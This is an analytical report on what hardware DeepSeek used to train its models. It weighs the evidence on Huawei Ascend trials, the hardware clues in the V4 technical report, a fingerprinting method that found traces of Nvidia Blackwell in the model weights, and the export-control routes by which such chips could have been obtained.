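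UE8M0 solves a problem with 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3, called E4M3, has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. The largest number it can store is 448, and the smallest positive number is about 0.002. Many values in a neural network fall outside this range, so before storing a block of numbers, the software divides them all by a shared scaling factor, which it later multiplies back in.

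UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factor, as IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It's Boosting China's Next‑Gen AI Chips* notes. The letter U stands for unsigned, and all eight bits go to the exponent, so the factor is always a power of two:

*scaling factor = 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷, where e is the whole number that the eight bits encode*

For example, E4M3 would round 0.0005 to zero. With a scaling factor of 2⁻¹⁹, the software stores 0.0005 × 2¹⁹ ≈ 262, which E4M3 rounds to 256. Multiplying by 2⁻¹⁹ then gives 0.00049, an error of about 2%. Multiplying by a power of two only changes a number's exponent, so it needs simpler circuits than a full multiplication.

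E4M3 stores the numbers themselves and UE8M0 stores their scaling factor, so a chip needs both kinds of format, although The Decoder describes UE8M0 as a replacement for E4M3. Since Huawei's 910C lacks FP8, DeepSeek's comment about UE8M0 referred to later hardware and didn't mean that it had solved the problems with the chips used in the failed attempt to train R2.

DeepSeek did not name the maker of the coming chips or say whether they were for training or inference, according to Jiang, in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency*. Investors were optimistic anyway, and shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20% in a day. Trivium China thought the markets had misunderstood the comment, in *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025). The UE8M0 FP8 format belongs to an industry standard from 2023, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips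 use the same kind of scaling, according to Longport's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?*. A model in this format suits Blackwell as well as future Chinese chips, so the format does not show which chips DeepSeek used for V3.1.

### Whether the two newspapers described the same attempt

The Journal's account differs from the Financial Times's in two details. The Journal described a "new flagship model" that was close to release in January 2026, whereas DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May 2025. The Journal also attributed the problems to chips from Huawei and other Chinese vendors, while the Financial Times mentioned only Huawei. Patel and colleagues listed R2 and V4 as separate models in September 2025, so at least some observers expected both.

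DeepSeek also had chances to try again. By August 2025, it was in talks with nearly all of China's leading chipmakers, according to a Phoenix News report cited by Geopolitechs. That would fit the Journal's mention of other vendors. On 29 August, two weeks after the Financial Times report, The Information reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its smaller models on Huawei chips, citing three people with knowledge of the effort.

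But the same article supports the view that there was only one attempt. It said that DeepSeek was still using Nvidia chips for its largest and most powerful models. If that was the company's policy by late August, a later attempt to train its flagship on Chinese chips would have reversed that policy within months of the first attempt failing. The trial the Journal described more likely took place earlier in the year, when DeepSeek was working on R2.

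The different names are weak evidence that there were two attempts. R1 was V3 with further training in reasoning, and a much stronger R2 would probably have needed a new base model. DeepSeek could have started building that base model for R2 and released a later version of it as V4, especially after V3.1 combined the V and R product lines. The Journal's "other domestic vendors" could have supplied chips for small tests during the main effort with Huawei.

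The two newspapers were probably describing a single effort with several trials during 2025, though neither gave enough detail to be sure. If so, their reports corroborate each other to the extent that their sources differ, but they are evidence of only one failure. If DeepSeek made two separate attempts with Chinese chips, both failed, and the evidence for the second failure is three sentences in the Journal.

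## DeepSeek-V4 and what its makers disclosed about hardware

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its new flagship model, on 24 April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not name the chip, the cluster size or the number of GPU-hours used for pre-training, all of which the company disclosed for V3. Most of the indirect evidence in the report points to Nvidia chips.

### Size and training compute

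V4 consists of two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and trained on 32 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives:

*V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations*

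*V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations*

V4-Pro therefore needed about three times as much computing as V3. As with V3, the true figures are somewhat higher than the rule gives.

V4-Pro would take 142 days to train on V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s at the same 39% MFU, and V4-Flash would take another 37. Both runs together would take 37 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis believed High-Flyer and DeepSeek owned. These estimates exclude experiments, failed runs and post-training. Still, DeepSeek could have trained a model of V4's size on chips bought legally before October 2023, so the size alone is not evidence that it used newer chips.

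### Traces of hardware in the technical report

DeepSeek mentions Huawei's chips in one sentence of *DeepSeek-V4*, writing that it validated its scheme for communication between experts on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs. This was the first time a DeepSeek technical report had mentioned the two together, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*, an article on a Hangzhou government website. The scheme made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and some work that requires quick responses up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek gives no speedup for pre-training, doesn't separate the results for the two platforms and doesn't name the Ascend model. It published only the CUDA version of the code, under the name MegaMoE.

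DeepSeek mentions its own machines only in the part on post-training, where it says that "our GPU cluster" interrupts running jobs to make room for urgent ones. DeepSeek calls Huawei's chips NPUs, so it probably meant Nvidia chips. But the passage is about generating answers for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek could have pre-trained the model on other machines.

Many kernels speed up the backward pass by letting several processing units add to the same total at once. The paper says DeepSeek instead gives each "SM" its own storage and adds up the results afterwards. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing units on its GPUs. Inference has no backward pass, so DeepSeek must have written these kernels for training, and apparently for Nvidia chips.

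DeepSeek also could not have run its normal training software on the Huawei chips available in 2025 without converting it to another number format. During post-training, DeepSeek stored the experts' parameters in a 4-bit format and converted them to FP8 for computation, which let it reuse its existing FP8 training framework unchanged. Huawei's 910C lacks FP8, and although the 950 series supports it, in April 2026 the South China Morning Post still expected those chips only by the end of the year.

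This evidence makes it unlikely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro mainly on Huawei chips, though it doesn't rule out a separate Ascend version for part of the work.

### Claims that Ascend chips trained V4

Some news reports said otherwise. In *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, Fortune's article on the launch, Gordon (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors to train V4, but did not quote the statement. In its English announcement, DeepSeek (2026) doesn't mention chips, and ends by asking readers to rely only on its official accounts. Reuters reported the same day, in a story carried by The Standard, that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. Reuters added that the company has acknowledged using Nvidia chips in general, without commenting on whether export bans covered them.

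Gordon may have attributed a statement by Huawei to DeepSeek. In a later version of the Reuters story, CP24's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips*, Huawei said its chips were used for some of V4's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which also cites Reuters, limits this to part of V4-Flash's training. The South China Morning Post described Huawei's announcement as being about inference and noted that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

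If Huawei's statement is accurate, its chips probably did a small share of the work. V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute, and Huawei claimed only part of that model's training. That part may not have included any pre-training. It could have been reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the chips then adjust the model's parameters. Generating the answers is inference, even though it happens during training, and DeepSeek lists it among the uses of the communication scheme it validated on Ascend. Huawei's chips could therefore have helped train V4-Flash by generating answers, without computing any gradients.

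In *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, an industry report from the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, Wang (2026) made the bolder claim that V4-Flash was the first general-purpose model whose developer had publicly said it used Chinese chips in training. The supporting chart credits an AI forum instead of DeepSeek. Wang also calls the MegaMoE kernel "MegaMoE2", apparently mistaking a footnote number for part of the name, and recommends shares in Chinese chip companies. The claim adds little to Huawei's own statement.

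According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a group that includes Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, but it started from the model DeepSeek had already released.

### When communication hides behind computation

DeepSeek designed V4 to work with slower links between chips, one of the weaknesses that the Financial Times's sources had named in Huawei's hardware. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send tokens to their experts, perform two rounds of matrix arithmetic and send the results back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups called waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. DeepSeek calculates a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times for V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance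 Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026). A gain that large is possible only if a simple kernel spends nearly half its time on communication.

The scheme can hide all of the communication only if it takes no longer than the computation. Let *C* be a chip's arithmetic speed, *B* the speed of its links, *V*<sub>comp</sub> the number of operations and *V*<sub>comm</sub> the number of bytes sent. The condition is then:

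*V*<sub>comm</sub> ÷ *B* ≤ *V*<sub>comp</sub> ÷ *C*, or equally *C* ÷ *B* ≤ *V*<sub>comp</sub> ÷ *V*<sub>comm</sub>

*DeepSeek-V4* works this out for one token and one expert in V4-Pro. Each token is a list of *h* = 7,168 numbers. The expert has three matrices with *h* × *d* entries each, where *d* = 3,072 is the expert's width. Every entry takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 6*hd* operations. The token travels to the expert as 8-bit numbers, one byte each, and the result comes back as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, for a total of 3*h* bytes. This gives:

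*C* ÷ *B* ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

The token's length *h* cancels out, leaving only the expert's width *d*. A wider expert does more arithmetic with each number it receives, so the links have more time to deliver the next ones. V4-Flash has narrower experts (*d* = 2,048), so its limit is stricter, at 4,096.

Huawei's 910C peaks at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its links carry 540 GB per second. That is about 1,390 operations per byte, well within the limit for either model. For V4-Pro, links of 122 GB per second would be enough. If the 540 GB counts traffic in both directions, as such ratings often do, the ratio doubles to about 2,790. If the 910C also has to send 16-bit numbers both ways because it lacks FP8, V4-Pro's limit falls to 4,608, which is still above the chip's ratio.

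Once a chip's links are fast enough to keep up with its arithmetic, faster links bring little benefit. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance rather than keep adding bandwidth. That suits Huawei, because a chip with slower arithmetic needs less bandwidth.

The condition assumes that arithmetic and links both run at their rated speeds. The 910C's 540 GB per second probably applies only between chips in the same server or supernode, a large group of chips that fast links join into one machine. Traffic that leaves the group uses a slower network, which might not reach 122 GB per second per chip. The slower network matters more for V4 than for V3, because DeepSeek dropped the rule that limited each token to experts on four servers. DeepSeek says it redesigned how the work is divided to keep training efficient. It may also have had a cluster with fast links between more chips, but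 we can't tell from the change which company made them.

The condition also leaves out the traffic from pooling gradients during training. DeepSeek adjusts most of V4's parameters with Muon, a method that needs the complete gradient of each matrix. DeepSeek halved the traffic for the experts' gradients by rounding them to 16 bits. The communication scheme therefore makes it practical to run V4 on Ascend chips, but removes only one of the obstacles to training on them.

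### Moving kernels between platforms

DeepSeek wrote most of V4's kernels in TileLang, a programming language for kernels. The developer describes an operation on blocks of numbers, and a compiler translates the description into instructions for a particular chip. Without these kernels, V4's architecture would have required hundreds of small standard operations, each with its own overhead. TileLang let DeepSeek combine most of them into larger kernels and try new designs quickly.

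TileLang could also make it easier to leave Nvidia, because a company could, in principle, keep its kernels and have the compiler translate them for Ascend. Wang claims that the same kernels compile for both platforms without changes to their core code. *DeepSeek-V4* makes no such claim, and its account of TileLang doesn't mention Ascend. The checks it describes compare TileLang kernels with hand-written CUDA ones. DeepSeek also matched the compiler's rules to those of Nvidia's compiler so that both could produce bit-for-bit identical results.

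AMD's experience with V4 suggests that TileLang kernels can run on chips from different makers, but that engineers still have to tune or replace them to get good speed. On launch day, V4-Pro produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X chip, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD's engineers then replaced slow general-purpose code with proper kernels, some of them in TileLang, and increased throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. They later moved an important attention kernel from TileLang to Triton, another kernel language.

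Huawei did much of this work itself. Shan and colleagues examined a recording of V4-Flash running on the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 for training and generating text. In the recording, the expert traffic goes through Huawei's own kernels, of a type the company introduced in 2024. To schedule V4's new attention method, Huawei used a small general-purpose processor on the chip, which avoids a slow detour through the server's main processor. These optimizations are for inference, and an Ascend version for training would also need kernels for the backward pass.

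### Loss spikes

V4's pre-training was unstable, which DeepSeek attributes to the model. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, should fall gradually over a run, but V4's sometimes jumped. DeepSeek's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, but the spikes returned. They found that the spikes always came with outliers, abnormally large values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing, the choice of experts for each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

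The first remedy, anticipatory routing, breaks this loop. Normally, the current parameters both process a token and choose its experts, so an outlier can immediately change the routing, which can produce more outliers. With anticipatory routing, the current parameters still process the token, but slightly older ones choose its experts. To avoid holding two sets of parameters in memory, the system fetches each batch a few steps early, chooses the experts then and stores the choices. Anticipatory routing slows training by about 20%, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later returns to normal training.

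The second remedy limits the outliers directly. Each expert multiplies two intermediate values, a linear component and a gate, in an operation called SwiGLU. DeepSeek kept the linear component between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so their product can't exceed about 100.

SwiGLU clamping may also help with 8-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek doesn't give this as a reason. An outlier raises the scaling factor of its whole FP8 block. If the largest number in a block is 100, the format can still represent values of about 0.0003. An outlier of 10,000 would round everything in the block below about 0.03 to zero.

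DeepSeek writes that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. If it was already testing parts of V4's design in its Ascend trials, some of the instability in the failed runs of 2025 may have come from the model rather than the chips. That would not explain the complaints about slow links and immature software.

DeepSeek made such problems easier to diagnose by writing deterministic kernels, which produce exactly the same bits each time they repeat a computation. Ordinary kernels often don't, because their parts finish in varying order and the order in which numbers are added affects how the sum is rounded. With deterministic kernels, engineers can repeat the step in which a spike occurred. If the result changes, the cause is probably a faulty chip or a timing error in the software, whereas an identical spike is more likely to come from the model, the data or a consistent error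 in a kernel. DeepSeek mentions debugging hardware as one benefit but doesn't describe finding a bad chip this way.

### The launch on Ascend

In February 2026, two months before the release, two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but had not shown it to Nvidia or AMD. Developers usually let the main chipmakers prepare their software before a release, but this time the Chinese companies got a head start of several weeks. Reuters could not determine why. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. He expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD, partly because AI coding tools have cut the time needed to adapt software "from months to weeks". The Reuters story, carried by The Standard, also reported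 a US official's allegation that DeepSeek had trained V4 on banned Blackwell chips.

He was largely right about Nvidia. Shan and colleagues found that two widely used open-source inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4 on Nvidia chips as soon as it came out. Their developers had probably seen the model's design in advance, even if Nvidia had not. Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, did worse. It relied on an assumed size for V4-Flash's token data, and for more than a week its default settings produced corrupted output for V4-Pro. AMD's slow start is consistent with a lack of early access, but Shan and colleagues attribute it to AMD's less mature software.

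Huawei announced on launch day that its entire line of Ascend supernodes supported V4. Both V4 models ran on its A2, A3 and 950 products, according to CGTN (2026). Shan and colleagues confirm that Huawei had working, optimized inference software that day, and report that DeepSeek has since served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips. V4 reached Nvidia and Huawei chips on the same day, whereas only Nvidia's software had worked from the start for V3 and R1. Gordon notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently warned that a DeepSeek release "on Huawei first" would be a horrible outcome for the United States.

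DeepSeek linked its prices to Huawei's production. According to a Reuters story by Baptista, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The company said the price could fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes were in use at scale in the second half of the year. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release* names the system as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and says the shortage also limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. The explanation fits the models' sizes. V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and fewer than six times as many in total, so computing costs alone would hardly justify a twelvefold price.

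V4-Pro's price fell sooner than DeepSeek had suggested. On 23 May the company made a 75% cut permanent, which lowered the top rate from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6, according to Geo News (2026). V4-Flash had launched at 2 yuan for output, so V4-Pro now cost about three times as much, close to the ratio of the two models' active parameters. DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend 950 chips had allowed the cut. The large deployments it had mentioned were still due in the second half of the year, so competition or more efficient software may have mattered more.

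## The allegation that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips

DeepSeek did not say which chips it used to pre-train V4. On 10 December 2025, before the model came out, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips that smugglers had brought into China. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter, and The Decoder probably took the word "smuggled" from this report. In February 2026 a US official made part of the same allegation, and in November a research group found traces of Blackwell hardware in the weights of both V4 models.

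There is now good evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, at least briefly. The evidence for smuggling is much weaker, because a Chinese company could also use these chips in another country, and some ways of doing so were probably legal at the time.

### The reports from unnamed sources

According to The Information's sources, the smugglers sent the chips to data centres in countries that could buy them legally, took the servers apart there and moved the pieces to China. The same six people described both the chips and the route, but some of them may have known about the route only by hearsay, because an engineer who runs jobs on a chip can see what model it is but not how it got there.

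Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), an AFP story. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia disputed the smuggling scheme but did not rule out that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips somewhere else. Nvidia also has an interest in the matter, since proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

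On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official also thought DeepSeek had relied on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one.

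The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department replied. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicising of trade and technology, but it did not address the allegation.

Reuters called the official's statement a confirmation by the US government, which is a strong word for the remarks of one unnamed person who offered no evidence. The official may have had separate intelligence, as the detail about Inner Mongolia suggests, but the government could also have spoken to some of The Information's sources. Reuters wrote that the model could come out within a week or so, but V4 appeared two months later, so either the official was wrong about the timing or DeepSeek changed its plans.

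The official did not say that anyone had smuggled the chips, but two former officials quoted in the same Reuters story assumed it. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the White House under President Biden, said that Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells" showed how few domestic chips they had. Chris McGuire, another Biden official, said that Chinese AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls. Reuters quoted no new evidence from either man. Both were commenting on whether Washington should let China buy the H200, and the allegation was useful to opponents of those sales.

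The prediction about technical indicators partly came true, since DeepSeek left its training hardware out of the V4 report. But a company that had rented Blackwell chips legally might also have omitted this, to protect its supplier from political pressure. If DeepSeek meant to hide its use of American hardware, it wasn't thorough, since its description of the training kernels still contains Nvidia's term for a processing unit.

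### How a chip leaves a trace in a model's weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue described another indicator, left in the model weights, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His group used no informants or leaked documents and examined only models that anyone can download.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. PyTorch, a common machine-learning program, does this on GPUs with a generator called Philox. The generator's output depends entirely on a starting value, the seed, so repeating the process with the same seed and settings produces the same numbers.

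The type of chip affects where these numbers end up. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a GPU divides the job among threads, which are strands of computation that run in parallel. For a large matrix, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads on each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each thread produces its own fixed series of numbers, and the threads take turns filling positions. In simplified form, with *N* threads and everything counted from zero:

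*the number at position i is number ⌊i ÷ N⌋ from thread (i mod N)*

Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, use 270,336 threads, and the B200 uses 303,104. Position 300,000 therefore gets the second number from thread 29,664 on a Hopper chip, but the first number from thread 300,000 on a B200. The two layouts agree only for the first 270,336 positions. One expert matrix in V4-Pro has about 22 million entries, so if a single chip filled it, nearly 99% of the entries would differ between the two types of chip.

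| Chips | SMs | Threads | DeepSeek model that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

Training then changes almost all of the numbers. A few keep their starting values nearly intact, such as those for tokens that never occur in the training text. The rest keep only a faint resemblance to what they were, but a faint resemblance is easy to detect across enough numbers. If two lists of *n* numbers have a correlation of *r*, the result differs from chance by roughly:

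*r × √n standard deviations, or sigma*

For an expert matrix with 22 million entries, a correlation of 0.01 is significant at 47 sigma, far above the 5 sigma physicists usually require before announcing a new particle.

The researchers tried many seeds and thread counts and kept the combination that best reproduced the pattern in part of a model's weights. They then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights they had set aside. A search through enough combinations will always find one that fits the first set by luck, but a lucky fit should fail on the second.

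*SeedPrints*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that untrained models already have slight biases towards certain predictions, depending on their seed, and that these biases last throughout training. This supports DePue's premise that a model's starting point stays detectable. The method uses predictions rather than weights and identifies only the seed, so it doesn't test his claim about chips.

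### How well the method works

Unemployment Labs checked its method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and got the right answer each time. For example, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method found 152 SMs. These results don't rule out errors, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 24 right.

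DeepSeek-V3 was among the models that matched Hopper, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own disclosure. But the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the older dispute over whether DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on H100s.

The group also found Hopper patterns in the newest models it could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Ant Group, another Chinese developer, released one model with a Hopper pattern in August 2026 and one with a Blackwell pattern in October. These results make it unlikely that the group mistook a general change in recent software for a change of chip.

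Chance is an even less likely explanation. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a cautious estimate, since the best match in ordinary random noise would typically reach a little over 7. The strongest matches for the six models with Blackwell patterns range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test they reported reached 20.

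A high sigma rules out coincidence, but another kind of chip could fill its matrices in the same order. The researchers found one candidate, AMD's MI300X, which an operator can set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. Nvidia and AMD chips round one calculation slightly differently, so the researchers looked at values where the results should differ. V4-Flash had 377 such values. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them.

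This test did not settle whether DeepSeek used AMD chips for V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely there too, because DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. The case is stronger for V4-Flash, whose pattern the researchers also reproduced on physical Blackwell chips. They did so for only one other model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An AMD explanation wouldn't help DeepSeek much anyway, since the United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

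### From a starting point to a training run

The trace dates from when software created the weights, which takes little time and few chips. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes as 16-bit numbers, and 17 B200s could hold them at once. A single chip could also create them piece by piece. The pattern therefore shows only that DeepSeek had access to at least one Blackwell chip, perhaps for a few minutes. DePue acknowledges in his summary that the finding is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips were used in training, although one of his headings calls the six models "Blackwell-trained".

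It is still the natural inference, because training software normally creates the weights on the chips that will train them, which avoids copying terabytes of data to another cluster. A company with both kinds of chip would also have little reason to create a model on its best hardware and then move the long, expensive run to slower machines. DeepSeek could have begun on Blackwell and finished elsewhere if it lost access partway through, but nothing public suggests that it did.

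A trace also can't show which chips a company used in later stages of training. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code trace back to a Hopper chip, except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300, presumably because Moonshot added that part later. Similarly, R1 should look like a Hopper model whatever chips DeepSeek used for its reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek built it from V3's weights.

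The fingerprint is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash on Nvidia hardware, but it does not rule out Huawei's statement that its chips did part of the training. DeepSeek could have used Huawei's Ascend chips afterwards, for example in reinforcement learning. A claim that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash entirely on Huawei chips would be hard to reconcile with the weights.

The two V4 models match different Blackwell products, which suggests that DeepSeek used at least two groups of machines. Nvidia sells the GB200 mainly in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs connected by thousands of cables. Smugglers would find such a rack much harder to take apart and rebuild than an ordinary eight-GPU server. V4-Pro's match with the GB200 or GB300 is therefore a weak hint that DeepSeek used a data centre abroad, at least for this larger model, though a well-equipped smuggling ring could presumably have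 rebuilt the racks in China.

Now that the method is public, developers can easily defeat it by creating the weights on an ordinary processor or choosing a different number of threads. The lack of a Blackwell pattern in a future model will therefore be poor evidence that a company has stopped using the chips. Someone could also imitate a Blackwell layout on other hardware, since the numbers follow a known formula, but DeepSeek had no reason to fake the use of a chip it wasn't supposed to have.

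### Whether the chips could have trained V4

Several thousand Blackwell chips would have been enough. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule. Suppose DeepSeek had 3,000 B200s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, and an MFU of 35%, slightly less than it achieved with V3. The pre-training would take:

*9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 4.1 million seconds, or just under seven weeks*

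V4-Flash would take another 12 days, for a total of about 60. V4 was released 135 days after The Information's report, so DeepSeek could have begun both runs on the day of the report and still had more than two months for post-training. If it was already using the chips by then, as the six people said, it also had time for failed attempts.

The result depends on the assumed MFU and number of chips. New chips need new kernels, and DeepSeek had less experience with Blackwell than with Hopper, so its MFU may have been lower. At an MFU of 25%, V4-Pro alone would take nine and a half weeks, which would still fit in the available time. With 2,000 chips at an MFU of 35%, it would take ten weeks.

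Unemployment Labs instead estimated the number of chips from the length of a typical run. Assuming two to three months for V4-Pro and the same 35%, it estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. For V4-Flash, it assumed six to eight weeks and estimated 1,000 to 1,500. These figures agree with The Information's "several thousand", but they don't independently confirm it, because Unemployment Labs assumed that DeepSeek trained both models on Blackwell and derived the rest from the models' size. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, so the arithmetic is sound when its assumptions hold. Owen notes that the researchers have little confidence in the exact numbers.

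Unemployment Labs estimates that a Blackwell GPU costs about $70,000, based on the reported cost of a large installation in Malaysia for ByteDance. At that price, a cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs would cost $140 million to $175 million, a large purchase for a company of DeepSeek's size. Renting would spread the cost. The seven-week run comes to 3.4 million GPU-hours, only about 30% more than V3's pre-training.

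None of this shows that DeepSeek needed Blackwell chips, since it may already have owned enough H800s. Pre-training V4-Pro on 3,000 H800s at the same MFU would take 108 days instead of 48. But DeepSeek also needed its H800s to serve users and run experiments. A second cluster would have let it train a flagship model without giving up either, and it may have been in a hurry after months of trouble with Ascend.

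The timing also fits the Journal's account. If DeepSeek gave up on Chinese chips during 2025, the Blackwells that The Information described in December could be the Nvidia chips it turned to. Neither publication's sources are known to have made that connection, and the Journal's phrase "some training workloads" could equally describe training on H800s.

### Four ways to get Nvidia chips

Whether anyone broke the law depends mostly on where the chips were, which can't be determined from the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same GB200 or GB300 pattern as V4-Pro, but the two companies' chips were reportedly in different countries. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network, while the official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek's were in China.

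**Smuggling into China.** This was illegal under American rules throughout the period. Exporters need a licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and so does anyone who sends them on from a third country. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some licences for China case by case, but only for weaker chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives one of the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

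*H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000*

The H200 qualifies, but the B200 is far over the limit. Unemployment Labs knew of no reported licence for any Blackwell shipment to China, and the official told Reuters that the United States wasn't shipping Blackwell chips there. If DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly broke the export rules, though not necessarily DeepSeek. The case for a violation depends entirely on that location. The public evidence for it is The Information's six sources and one official who said the chips were "likely" there.

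A Chinese company might instead buy chips through a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia and keep them there. The United States has required a licence for this since 17 November 2023 if the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new regulation. That left the status of the older requirement unclear, and some companies wondered whether it had lapsed too.

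The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the requirement had applied all along. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* calls the gap a potential loophole that the department itself had created.

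The uncertain period, from May 2025 to May 2026, covers most of V4's likely development. A subsidiary that bought Blackwells then without a licence broke the rules as BIS reads them, but its supplier could argue that the department had given the impression that such purchases were allowed. BIS also let legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice. No public account describes a DeepSeek subsidiary that owned such chips, so this route is only a possibility for DeepSeek.

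A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". He said a GPU could sit in Malaysia in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the controls before November 2026 in the same way, and the Journal reported in January that such deals were generally thought to be legal.

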